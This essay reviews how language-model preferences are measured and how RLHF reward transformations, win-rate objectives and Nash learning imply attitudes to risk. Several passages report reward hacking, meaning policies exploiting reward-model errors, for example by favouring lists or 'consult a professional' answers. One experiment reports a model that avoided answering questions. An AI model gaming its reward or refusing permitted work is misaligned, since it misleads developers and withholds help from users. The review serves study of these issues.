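Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of measuring one model's preferences over gambles with outcomes of $0, $50 and $100. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for the guaranteed sum worth as much as each gamble, and had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. Each chosen gamble was paired with a new random one in the next round. If the model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the number of rounds in which each gamble is chosen is proportional to its strength. The pairwise choices gave a much more detailed picture of its preferences than the stated sums.

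Zhu and colleagues used the maps to find ways to make the model bolder or more cautious. Researchers could also use the pairwise map to answer the question about averaging. As the chance of $100 rises and the chance of $0 falls, the strengths of the gambles would rise linearly for someone like Omar and exponentially for someone like Ruth.

Stated sums of money also have problems. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single set of dollar values could reproduce six models' answers about flights, apartments and hotels.

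### From fitted utilities to behaviour

Calling these fitted numbers utilities suggests that a model would act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted Thurstone utilities to choices about lives saved across countries, religions and animal species, and about public policies. These utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average, which supports the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that a single scale describes most of a model's choices. None of the outcomes were gambles, so the study doesn't repeat the gamble test.

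The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome was high on the model's own scale in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
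|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better or worse in response to the prompt, but their preferences between outcomes had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. This may be because the models did not believe that any sponsor existed, or because a model writes as well as it can unless something stops it. Still, it would be rash to assume that a model's fitted utilities describe goals it pursues outside the questions used to estimate them.

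This gap matters less for reward learning than it might seem. A developer who uses a model in place of human annotators needs its choices between outputs to reflect the trade-offs the developer wants, but the model doesn't have to care which output wins. Almost all of these experiments asked models about events or money, so they don't show how a model's scores for replies would relate to its preferences between gambles over replies. They do show how easily the labelling procedure can change the spacing of the scores.

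A higher temperature shrinks every log-odds gap proportionally, so the developer can correct for it by adjusting β, except at a temperature of zero, where the labels for each pair are unanimous. Position is more troublesome because models often favour the option with a particular label, especially when they are nearly indifferent. Several of Buchanan and Foster's models almost always picked the same letter when given two identical portfolios. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, so they present each pair in both orders and average the frequencies. Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds instead.

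Correcting for position bias by averaging log-odds can give a different scale from averaging frequencies. Suppose a model's log-odds of picking the better of two outputs would be 1 without position bias, and that being shown first adds 3 to an output's log-odds. The model picks the better output 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds recovers the value of 1, but averaging the frequencies gives 55%, or log-odds of 0.2. For a pair with unbiased log-odds of 4, averaging the frequencies gives about 1.9. The ratio between the two pairs' log-odds therefore rises from 4 to about 9, and no choice of β can undo this.

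## Reshaping scores or replacing them with win rates

Developers sometimes change the spacing between scores deliberately, by passing each score through an increasing function before the optimizer averages the scores. A labelling procedure can also change the spacing by accident. For a single reward model and prompt, the function preserves the ranking of outputs that are certain but can change the ranking of gambles over outputs, so choosing the function means choosing an attitude to risk. Researchers who propose these functions mostly give other reasons for them.

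### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose replacing the score r(y) with

u(y) = log σ( r(y) − r_ref ),

where r_ref is the score of a chosen reference output for the same prompt. Since σ(r(y) − r_ref) is the probability that y beats the reference output, u is the logarithm of that probability.

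One way to derive the utility u is to start from the desired policy and work backward. An output counts as good if a person would prefer it to the reference output. The desired policy is the original model's output distribution, conditioned on the output being good. By Bayes' rule, it gives each output y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · P(good | y). The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β), so at β = 1 the two match if u(y) = log P(good | y).

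They also give a practical reason. Suppose one output beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second output against the first by 10, while training on u multiplies them by 1.01. If the reference output is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably. In their words, "Bradley-Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities".

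If the useless letter A is the reference, A, B and C have values of −0.69, −0.20 and −0.02. The indifference probability for B is then 0.49/0.67, or about 0.73, compared with 0.375 for the raw scores. If we stretch these values to run from 0 to 4, as for Omar, Ruth and Ines, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes B 48% of the time instead of 18%.

The logarithm makes the objective more cautious than Ines, whose indifference probability is 0.66. Like any user who only wants a letter better than A, she maximizes the probability of getting one. The derivation uses the logarithm to cancel the exponential in the penalized optimum, so this caution isn't based on anyone's choices between gambles. As with preference matching, the formula is right for someone who wants a particular distribution over outputs.

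The choice of reference output determines how risk-averse the objective is. The indifference probability for B is 0.62 when B is the reference and 0.43 when C is. If the scores measure riskless value, the relative risk aversion at any output equals the probability that the output beats the reference. Relative risk aversion is therefore close to 0 for outputs far below the reference and close to 1 for outputs far above it.

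Wang and colleagues recommend a reference score that is good but achievable for the model. For helpfulness, they use the 85th percentile of the original model's scores. The reference policy in the letters example writes A 60% of the time and B 30%, so its 85th percentile is B. If it wrote C 20% of the time, the 85th percentile would be C, and the indifference probability would drop from 0.62 to 0.43. With a better starting model, the objective would favor riskier choices, even though the user's attitude to risk hadn't changed.

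Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on dialogues with both raw and transformed scores, using many penalty strengths for each. At every KL distance from the original model, the transformed scores gave a higher win rate according to two separate judge models. Varying the penalty accounts for any difference in units between the scores, so this is good evidence that the shape of the function matters. The models trained on transformed scores also less often formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a professional, two tricks that the reward models scored too highly.

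Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, since it only shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of zero did worse than using raw scores, probably because a score of zero can mean a terrible output on one prompt and an excellent one on another.

The transformed scores also led to fewer outputs with very low or very high scores. Wang and colleagues count both changes as improvements, because they attribute the very high scores to reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward model). But some of the high-scoring outputs may have been excellent. In that case, the model produced fewer excellent outputs in exchange for fewer useless ones, and whether that was worthwhile depends on the user's attitude to risk.

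### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use

u(y) = σ( r(y) − r_ref ),

averaged over one or more outputs from the original model. Their reasons concern training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network called a critic to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. They conclude that rewards should be bounded. They also want rewards to rise quickly at first and then level off, because they find that training is more stable at low scores and more prone to reward hacking at high ones.

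With A as the only reference, this is Ines's scale. The sigmoid curves upwards below the reference and downwards above it, so the scale is risk-seeking among outputs worse than the reference and risk-averse among better ones. A developer who adopted it to be cautious but chose an excellent reference output would get an objective much more risk-seeking than the raw scores.

Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO, using several kinds of reward. For each reward, the table shows the trained model's win rate against the original model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

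| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores ruined the model, and passing them through a sigmoid worked best. Rescaling them by their minimum and maximum worked nearly as well. For a given minimum and maximum, this rescaling changes only the unit and zero point of the scores, so every indifference probability stays the same. Most of the improvement over raw scores therefore didn't require a different attitude to gambles.

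A likely explanation is that the sigmoid strengthens the penalty relative to the score gaps. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so with the same β the penalty is at least four times as heavy, relative to those gaps, as it is with raw scores. When Fu and colleagues kept the raw scores and raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the win rate also improved. The sigmoid made less difference with an algorithm that has no critic, which supports their explanation that it helps by stabilizing the critic. It did little to raise the best win rate reached during training, and mainly helped the model stay near its best for longer.

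### Utility functions from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) appeal directly to risk attitudes in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They draw on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe the utility of a good. With bread, for example, more is always better, but each extra loaf adds less utility. An extra loaf is worth almost nothing to someone with a huge supply and an enormous amount to someone who is starving.

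Their transformation sets a threshold τ for an acceptable score. Above the threshold, the value is ( (r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1 ) / (1 − γ), where γ sets how quickly extra score loses value, and γ = 1 gives log(r − τ + 1). Below the threshold, the value is k(r − τ), where k sets the penalty for falling short. They tried several combinations and kept the one with the best average win rate, which was γ = 1, k = 2 and τ = 0. With these settings, the value changes twice as fast with the score just below the threshold as just above it, which resembles what economists call loss aversion.

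With the letters' scores of 0, 1.5 and 4, this gives an indifference probability of 0.57. Subtracting 1.5 from all three scores changes no Bradley–Terry probability, but it puts the threshold at B and raises the indifference probability to 0.71. Subtracting 4 instead puts the threshold at C, and the indifference probability returns to 0.375 because all the letters are then on the straight part of the curve. The next table compares the three transformations.

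| Number averaged | Reference or threshold at A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Sigmoid | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Utility-inspired (γ = 1, k = 2) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.375 |

The curve here applies to scores instead of loaves, so it describes risk aversion only if a score gap of 1 already means the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

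In the experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. A larger model compared its outputs with those of a model trained on the same sum without the transformation. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Transformation of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
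|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above the threshold, slope 2 below | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Logarithm above, slope 1 below | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Straight line above, slope 2 below | 65% | 52% | 60% |

Most of the benefit came from the steeper penalty. Without it, the model avoided answering questions and became much less helpful. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line lowered harmlessness by 10 points and raised helpfulness by 8, so these results provide little support for diminishing returns.

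Transforming one of two scores before adding them also changes the ranking of sure outputs. Wang and colleagues give an example where one output beats its reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, while another does so 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The sums of their raw scores are equal, but the sum of the log-sigmoids is higher for the balanced output. If judgments of the two qualities are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log-probability that an output beats its reference on both. Annotators could check this preference by comparing the two outputs directly, but they can't check a transformation of a single score that way.

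### Win rates in place of log-odds

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place standard RLHF within a family of objectives. The policy π writes an output y, a fixed opponent μ writes an output y′ to the same prompt, and training maximizes

E over y from π and y′ from μ of [ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds function Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives standard reward maximization. The identity function Ψ(q) = q gives the policy's expected win rate against μ, and this version is called identity preference optimization (IPO).

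Several earlier attitudes to gambles belong to this family. With A as the opponent, log-odds give Ruth's scale, q itself gives Ines's, the odds q/(1 − q) give Omar's, and the logarithm of q gives the log-sigmoid transformation. The choice of opponent doesn't matter for Ruth or Omar, because changing it only adds a constant to every score on Ruth's scale and multiplies every strength on Omar's by the same number. For Ines's scale and the log-sigmoid transformation, it changes the spacing.

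Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the win rate, which is the value under the identity. At β = 0.1, the log-odds increase multiplies an output's odds by about 10 billion, while the win-rate increase multiplies them by 1.09.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an equivalent loss for training directly on labelled pairs. For each pair, the loss is the squared difference between 1/(2β) and how much training has changed the log-odds of the chosen output against the rejected one.

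At β = 0.1, the loss is smallest when the model's log-odds of y over y′ have risen by 5 if annotators always choose y, or by 3 if they choose it 80% of the time. If the true rate is 80% but there are only three labels and all of them favor y, the best increase would therefore be 5 instead of 3, which is two thirds too large. Using the log-odds of the observed win rate as the target would make the increase infinite.

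*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its reference value. Both could fall together while the model shifts towards outputs that nobody compared.

### How the opponent changes the attitude to gambles

Maximizing a win rate against a fixed opponent still means choosing a utility scale. The win rate is an average of one number per output, so it ranks gambles exactly as a vNM utility would. The table compares the adequate letter B with a coin toss between A and C. The reference policy is the same as before, and the optimized policy is the one that raw scores produce at β = 1.

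| Opponent | Win rate of B | Win rate of the coin toss | Implied indifference probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Always C | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Reference policy | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Optimized policy | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The adequate letter beats A more often than the coin toss does. But the coin toss beats the adequate letter in 55% of direct comparisons, because C nearly always beats B and A occasionally does. An adequate letter usually beats a weak opponent, but only an excellent letter has much chance against a strong one.

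A tenant who writes to a landlord sends only one letter, which may not compete with the letters other policies would have written. The opponent in a win rate is usually just whichever model wrote the outputs in the comparison data.

Developers often collect new comparisons from the latest model, which changes the opponent. In the table, replacing the reference policy with the optimized policy as the opponent lowers the implied indifference probability from 0.52 to 0.24. The new objective therefore allows a much higher risk of a useless letter, even though the annotators and users are the same.

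Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this dependence for IPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They prove that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, outputs with higher scores always have higher win rates, whatever the opponent. If choices don't follow the formula, changing the opponent can change how outputs rank by win rate. For any number of outputs above two, they construct consistent majority preferences under which the choice of opponent can put the best output in any position except last.

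They also prove that an opponent that writes better outputs can widen the gaps in win rate between good outputs, making the trained policy less varied. In the letters example, the gap between C and B grows from 0.27 to 0.40 when the optimized policy replaces the reference policy as the opponent. Chen and colleagues show that if each round's policy becomes part of the next round's opponent and reference policy, aggressive updates can make training collapse towards a few outputs, or oscillate when preferences are cyclic. They also identify settings that guarantee training will settle down.

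### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback does not fix an opponent in advance. It defines the preference between two policies as

P(π ≻ π′) = E over y from π and y′ from π′ of [ P(y ≻ y′) ],

and looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. Without a KL penalty, and for a single prompt, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery: a distribution over outputs that wins at least half the time against every other distribution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes how developers approximate it by training a policy against opponents made from its own earlier versions.

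This rule doesn't require a vNM utility, and in general no vNM utility could reproduce its preferences between policies. Suppose a coin toss between A and C beats B 55% of the time. Now change both policies so that each writes A with 75% probability and otherwise does what it did before. The coin-toss policy then writes A 87.5% of the time and C 12.5% of the time, while the other writes A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The policy with B now wins 51% of the time. Mixing both policies with A in the same proportion has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

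Transitivity can also fail, even when everyone agrees on a strict ranking of the outputs. Suppose nine letters are numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three policies each write one of three letters at random.

- Policy X writes letter 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy Y writes letter 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy Z writes letter 3, 5 or 7.

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of the nine possible pairings. If a developer could train only these three policies, none would be best by win probability.

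If the policy can write any letter, letter 9 beats every other, so the maximal lottery always selects it, as maximizing the average score would. The two approaches differ when no output beats all the others, or when the Borda winner differs from the majority's choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both cases in their paper on maximal lotteries, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours and a small Gemma 2 model. When three of five people liked blue best but red had the higher Borda count, standard RLHF produced red almost every time and the game-based method produced blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while the game-based method produced each colour about a third of the time.

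Spreading probability evenly over a cycle is a sensible response to that kind of disagreement. It doesn't help a single user with consistent preferences who has to choose between B and a coin toss. Nash learning would select the coin toss because its letter is better 55% of the time. Ines would still choose B. She agrees with every comparison behind the 55%, but she also cares how much she loses in the other 45%.

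A KL penalty restores a utility scale. At the equilibrium, the policy is the best response to itself, so it is also the optimal policy for a person whose utilities are win rates against it. For the three letters, this person's indifference probability for B is 0.49 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1. Changing β can alter the implied attitude to gambles in Nash learning, unlike with fixed scores, because a weaker penalty allows a stronger opponent.

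There is also a welfare argument for Nash learning. The survey on social choice reports that its worst-case guarantee for average utility is essentially the best possible among methods that use one anonymous comparison per annotator. The guarantee assumes that each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that their log-odds are η times the difference in utility. For large η, the best policy's average utility can be up to about η/2 times that of the Nash policy, while the worst-case ratio for standard RLHF is at least about η. This is an advantage if the assumptions hold, but the second already treats log-odds as a measure of the utility to be averaged.

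### Do good results justify a transformation?

The best defence of these methods is that a developer has to use some scale, and there is no special reason to think raw log-odds are the right one. If using a sigmoid produces a working model and using raw scores produces one that loses 99.9% of its comparisons, the developer should use the sigmoid, because hardly anyone would prefer the second model, whatever their attitude to gambles.

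The results are harder to interpret when both models work, because most of these experiments measure success by a win rate against a fixed model, and that measure implies its own risk preference. The adequate letter would rank above the coin toss if the baseline always wrote A and below it if the baseline always wrote B, even if the judges agreed about every pair of letters. Fu and colleagues come close to training on their own benchmark, since their reward estimates the probability of beating the original model and their tests count how often the trained model does so.

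Using human judges doesn't solve this problem if they also compare single answers. Two of the authors compared 200 pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from a model trained with the sigmoid, and chose the trained model's answer about 70% of the time. This is evidence that the answers improved, but it doesn't show whether users would accept more useless answers in return for more excellent ones.

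A developer can also defend flattening high scores without making any claim about users. Very high scores are often overestimates, so it makes sense to optimize for them less strongly. This is a good reason, but the right amount of flattening depends on how large those errors are. If the reward model were perfectly accurate, this reason would no longer apply, but Ines would still want the adequate letter.

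## Measuring utility from choices between gambles or between policies

A developer can find out whether users are more like Ruth or Ines by asking them about gambles. In health economists' standard gamble, a person chooses between having an illness for certain and taking a treatment that may cure or kill them. Developers can use the same method for outputs with little change.

### A standard gamble for outputs

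Suppose a developer shows a user a useless letter A, an adequate letter B and an excellent letter C, and asks which of two policies the user would rather use. The first policy always writes B. The second writes C with probability p and A otherwise. Almost anyone would choose the second when p is close to 1 and the first when p is close to 0. The developer varies p until the user finds the two policies equally good. That value of p is the user's indifference probability for B, and so it is B's utility on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1.

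Suppose the answer is 0.6. With scores of 0, 1.5 and 4, a gamble between the worst and best outputs matches the middle one in expected score when p is 0.375, so the scores give the wrong choice for every p between 0.375 and 0.6. The developer can correct this by training on 0, 0.6 and 1 instead and adjusting β to the new unit.

Real users don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the developer should ask at several values of p and look for the one at which the user picks each option half the time. Suppose this user picks B 60% of the time when p is 0.5 and 40% of the time when p is 0.7. Ruth would pick B only 38% of the time when p is 0.5. Telling this user from Ruth with the p = 0.5 question alone takes about 50 answers, if we accept a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

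The halfway point has a similar meaning under both models of noisy expected utility. It is B's utility in the Fechner model and the median of the user's indifference probability in random expected utility, where that probability changes from one occasion to the next. Averaging the values people state is less reliable. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that, under common assumptions about noise, expected utility theory is compatible with a very wide range of average stated values.

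Nobody could run a standard gamble for every output that a reward model scores. But if a person's utility is an increasing function f of the score, the developer could estimate f by running standard gambles on a few letters with scores spread between those of A and C, then use it to convert all the other scores to utilities. This assumes that f is the same for every prompt, but someone might be willing to gamble on a birthday poem and not on the dose of a medicine.

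Gambles can also put utilities for different prompts in the same units. Suppose a developer can choose between a model that certainly improves the letter and one that improves the medical answer with probability p, with everything else equal. If the developer finds these equally good at p = 1/3, they value the medical improvement three times as much as the better letter.

### Estimating utilities from noisy answers

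Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, give a method for turning such answers into utilities. They assume the Fechner model over gambles, with Gumbel noise added to each gamble's expected utility. If s is the scale of the noise, the person picks gamble W over gamble Y with probability

P(W ≻ Y) = σ( (E u(W) − E u(Y)) / s ).

The unknowns are s and the utility of each outcome.

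Number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to N (best), and set u₁ = 0 and u_N = 1. For question k, let d_kj be the chance of outcome j under the gamble the person picked, minus its chance under the gamble they rejected. The expected utility of the first gamble then exceeds that of the second by Σ_j d_kj u_j. The utilities and noise scale that make the answers most probable are the ones that minimize

Σ_k log( 1 + exp( −Σ_j d_kj u_j / s ) ).

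The sum is hard to minimize directly because it divides one unknown by another, so Chen and Liu replace each ratio u_j/s with a single unknown, θ_j. The sum is convex in θ, so any local minimum is a global minimum and standard software can find it. The noise scale is then 1/θ_N and the utilities are θ_j/θ_N. Apart from any restrictions on the shape of u, this is logistic regression again, with differences in probability as the features.

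For the letters, θ_A is 0, so the log-odds of picking B over a chance p of C are θ_B − p·θ_C. The user who picks B 60% of the time at p = 0.5 and 40% of the time at p = 0.7 has log-odds of 0.405 and −0.405, so θ_C = 4.05 and θ_B = 2.43. B's utility is therefore 2.43/4.05 = 0.6, and the noise scale is about a quarter of the distance from A to C.

Chen and Liu consider utility over money, so they also require it to increase with the amount, be concave and not be too steep. These restrictions keep the problem convex, and in their simulations the first two reduced the number of questions needed. A developer could similarly require better letters to have higher utilities. Requiring concavity would mean placing the letters on a numerical scale and assuming the risk aversion that the developer is trying to measure. The method also works without this requirement.

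If no allowed utility function gives the chosen gambles a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best fit has infinite noise, which is equivalent to random answering. If some utility function explains every answer, the best fit has no noise and θ grows without limit, as Bradley–Terry scores do when annotators are unanimous. Chen and Liu keep θ finite by setting a minimum for s.

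They prove that the estimates converge to the true values under two conditions. First, the questions must vary enough to separate the outcomes, which means the table of probability differences, with one row per question and one column for each outcome except the worst, must have full rank. Repeating the question about B at p = 0.5 a thousand times would not satisfy this, but alternating between 0.5 and 0.7 would. Second, the number of questions K must grow faster than the number of outcomes N, because the error shrinks in proportion to √(N/K). With a fixed set of letters, halving the error takes four times as many questions. In reward modelling, almost every new response is a new outcome, so asking one question about each would never be enough.

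A table of comparisons can meet the rank condition without including any gambles. For example, comparing B with A and C with A, all for certain, gives a table of full rank. Given only these comparisons, the method returns the Bradley–Terry scores and a utility of 0.375 for B. The convergence theorem still applies, because it assumes that the person wavers between gambles and between sure outputs on the same scale. The user with an indifference probability of 0.6 violates that assumption. Their answers about gambles predict that they would pick B over A 92% of the time, but they actually do so 82% of the time. A developer should therefore fit the utilities to questions about gambles and use the comparisons between finished letters as a check. The developer can also check whether a choice rate of 90% falls to 75%, as predicted, when both options are mixed evenly with a third output.

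Chen and Liu tested the method only on a simulated person choosing between gambles over sums of up to $100,000. Asking more questions steadily reduced the error when they estimated the noise scale along with the utilities, but hardly reduced it when they fixed the noise scale at a wrong value. In another test, with 200 possible sums and 1,000 questions, the largest error in θ averaged 0.15 for sets of questions with full rank and 0.24 for sets without it. That difference supports the theory, but the true values of θ ranged only from 0 to 0.1, so even the smaller error was larger than the whole range. The simulated person was so erratic that they would have picked $100,000 over nothing just 52% of the time. Real people should be easier to measure, though unlike the simulated one, they may not follow the assumed model.

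### Choosing informative gambles

In experiments reviewed by Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022) in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, people who faced the same pair of gambles twice made the same choice about 75% to 85% of the time. The researchers simulated people who were roughly that consistent and whose utility for a sum x was x^α, where an α below 1 means risk aversion. Each simulated person answered 60 questions, and the researchers tried to estimate α from the answers. The true values were 0.8 and 1.2, so an error above 0.2 could make a risk-averse person look risk-seeking.

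| How the researchers chose the gambles | Average error in α | Errors above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 72% |
| Excluding pairs with an obvious winner | 21% | 42% |
| Only pairs on which plausible people disagree | 12% | 17% |

With random gambles, about 35% of the simulated people were classified as risk-averse when they were risk-seeking, or the reverse. This happens partly because different combinations of curvature and noise can produce the same choice rates. Olschewski and colleagues give two questions on which a cautious person and a bold one, with different amounts of noise, both split their choices 74 to 26 on the first and 63 to 37 on the second. No realistic number of repetitions of those questions would distinguish the two people.

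For the letters, the useful values of p lie between the indifference probabilities of plausible users. At p = 0.9, Omar, Ruth and Ines would all usually take the gamble, so their answers would rarely distinguish them. A question at 0.5 distinguishes Ines from Ruth, and a question at 0.2 distinguishes Ruth from Omar.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure utility without gambles by asking labelers to rank two responses and then state the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from two public datasets. They reported that stating an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than ranking alone. On a small shared set, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

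The training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces the usual loss for each pair with

( β log(π(better)/π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse)/π_ref(worse)) − w )²,

where w is the stated amount. The policy therefore moves further on pairs where labelers would pay more.

Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in each choice but doesn't specify how often large and small improvements occur in a dataset. A distribution of these amounts that is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve therefore doesn't contradict it, though Whitfill and Slocum offer that distribution as evidence against it. The experiment in which labelers judged whole models is better evidence. The two models in each comparison differed on only three prompts, which made it practical to ask labelers which model they preferred overall. Each training method then assigned a weight to each model, and the researchers counted the method as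 correct if it gave more weight to the preferred one.

| Cases | CDPO correct | DPO correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The 48 on which the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages for the 48 disagreements add up to more than 100 because either answer counted as correct when a labeler found the models equally good. That must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, CDPO agreed with the labeler 32 times. This is a large difference, but it may be somewhat overstated because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results. The result shows that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, but not whether a labeler would accept a risk of the useless letter for a chance of the excellent one.

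They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preferences simulated by a reward model. CDPO used the exact difference in reward for each pair, while DPO used only which response was better. CDPO's final outputs had a 50% higher average reward, and CDPO was already ahead after 2,000 training steps of where DPO was after 14,000. A developer could gain roughly this much if people could report their utility differences perfectly.

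The gains were smaller when the same training used the labelers' real judgments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

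As one would hope, CDPO gave up some style for substance, but most of the figures are close to 50%, and the style percentages could have come from as few as nine pairs. The results also depend heavily on the penalty. At β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time.

### When willingness to pay equals utility

A user with m dollars who would pay at most w to replace letter B with letter C finds C with m − w dollars exactly as good as B with m dollars. Both options are certain, so w measures a riskless value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough data of this kind would select the best model, but they assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that the vNM utility of having m dollars and letter y is m + v(y), where v(y) is the letter's value in dollars. Under this assumption, w equals v(C) − v(B), and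 average dollar value ranks gambles over letters correctly.

Suppose two tenants would each pay $150 to have B instead of A, and $400 to have C instead of A. Let x be a tenant's money plus the dollar value of the letter to them. The first tenant's utility is x, so their indifference probability for B is 150/400, or 0.375. The second tenant's utility is −exp(−0.0048x), which gives an indifference probability of 0.6. Both tenants satisfy the vNM axioms, and both would state the same amount for every improvement, because each is indifferent between situations with the same x. Willingness to pay therefore doesn't determine the function that converts dollars to utility, just as Bradley–Terry scores don't determine the function that converts scores to utility.

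The problem nearly disappears when little is at stake. If the amounts were $1.50 and $4, the second tenant's indifference probability would be 0.377, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a range of $4. So the assumption is reasonable for ordinary chatbot replies, as long as what people would pay doesn't depend on how much money they have and their utility has no sharp bend. It is least reasonable for outputs that could lead to an eviction or an overdose, where a mistake about the spacing would do the most harm and people's stated amounts may be limited by what they can afford.

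To put labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth, but it would also shrink the amounts of a labeler who happened to receive more of the important prompts. The labelers also never actually paid, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments gave fairly similar results. They suggest lottery choices for future work. The two methods could be combined, with stated amounts setting the trade-offs between prompts and a few gambles measuring how utility curves as the dollar amount changes.

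### Showing sets of outputs

A set of samples shows an annotator what a policy would be like to use, which they would have to imagine from a gamble described in words. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when language models answered each open-ended query 50 times, the answers were often similar or repetitive. Its 31,250 human judgments are of single responses and pairs, and an annotator who sees one response can't tell whether the other 49 are similar.

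*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) trains on preferences between sets of responses. If a user asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a set of varied digits is better than a set of 3s. For each set, the method averages the members' implicit rewards, which DPO uses in place of scores, and trains the model to give the preferred set the higher average.

That average fits the expected-utility rule, but the preference for variety does not. Someone who finds 3 and 5 equally good, but strictly prefers a policy that mixes them to one that always writes 3, violates the independence axiom. No utility function over single digits can represent this preference. The preference is still sensible for someone who will see many digits, because the outcome is then the whole set, and a developer would have to assign utilities to sets.

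Sets of letters need careful instructions for the same reason. An annotator might compare ten copies of B with a set of six Cs and four As. If a computer will send one letter at random, the annotator faces a standard gamble with p = 0.6. If ten tenants will each receive one letter, the annotator is deciding how to distribute letters among people. If the user can read all ten and send the best, a single C is enough to make the mixed set better. Without instructions, annotators may assume any of these three situations.

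The mix of outputs in a small set also varies by chance. A policy that writes C 40% of the time produces six or more Cs in about one in six sets of ten. A developer who wants to measure utilities can avoid this by assembling the sets in exact proportions instead of sampling them.

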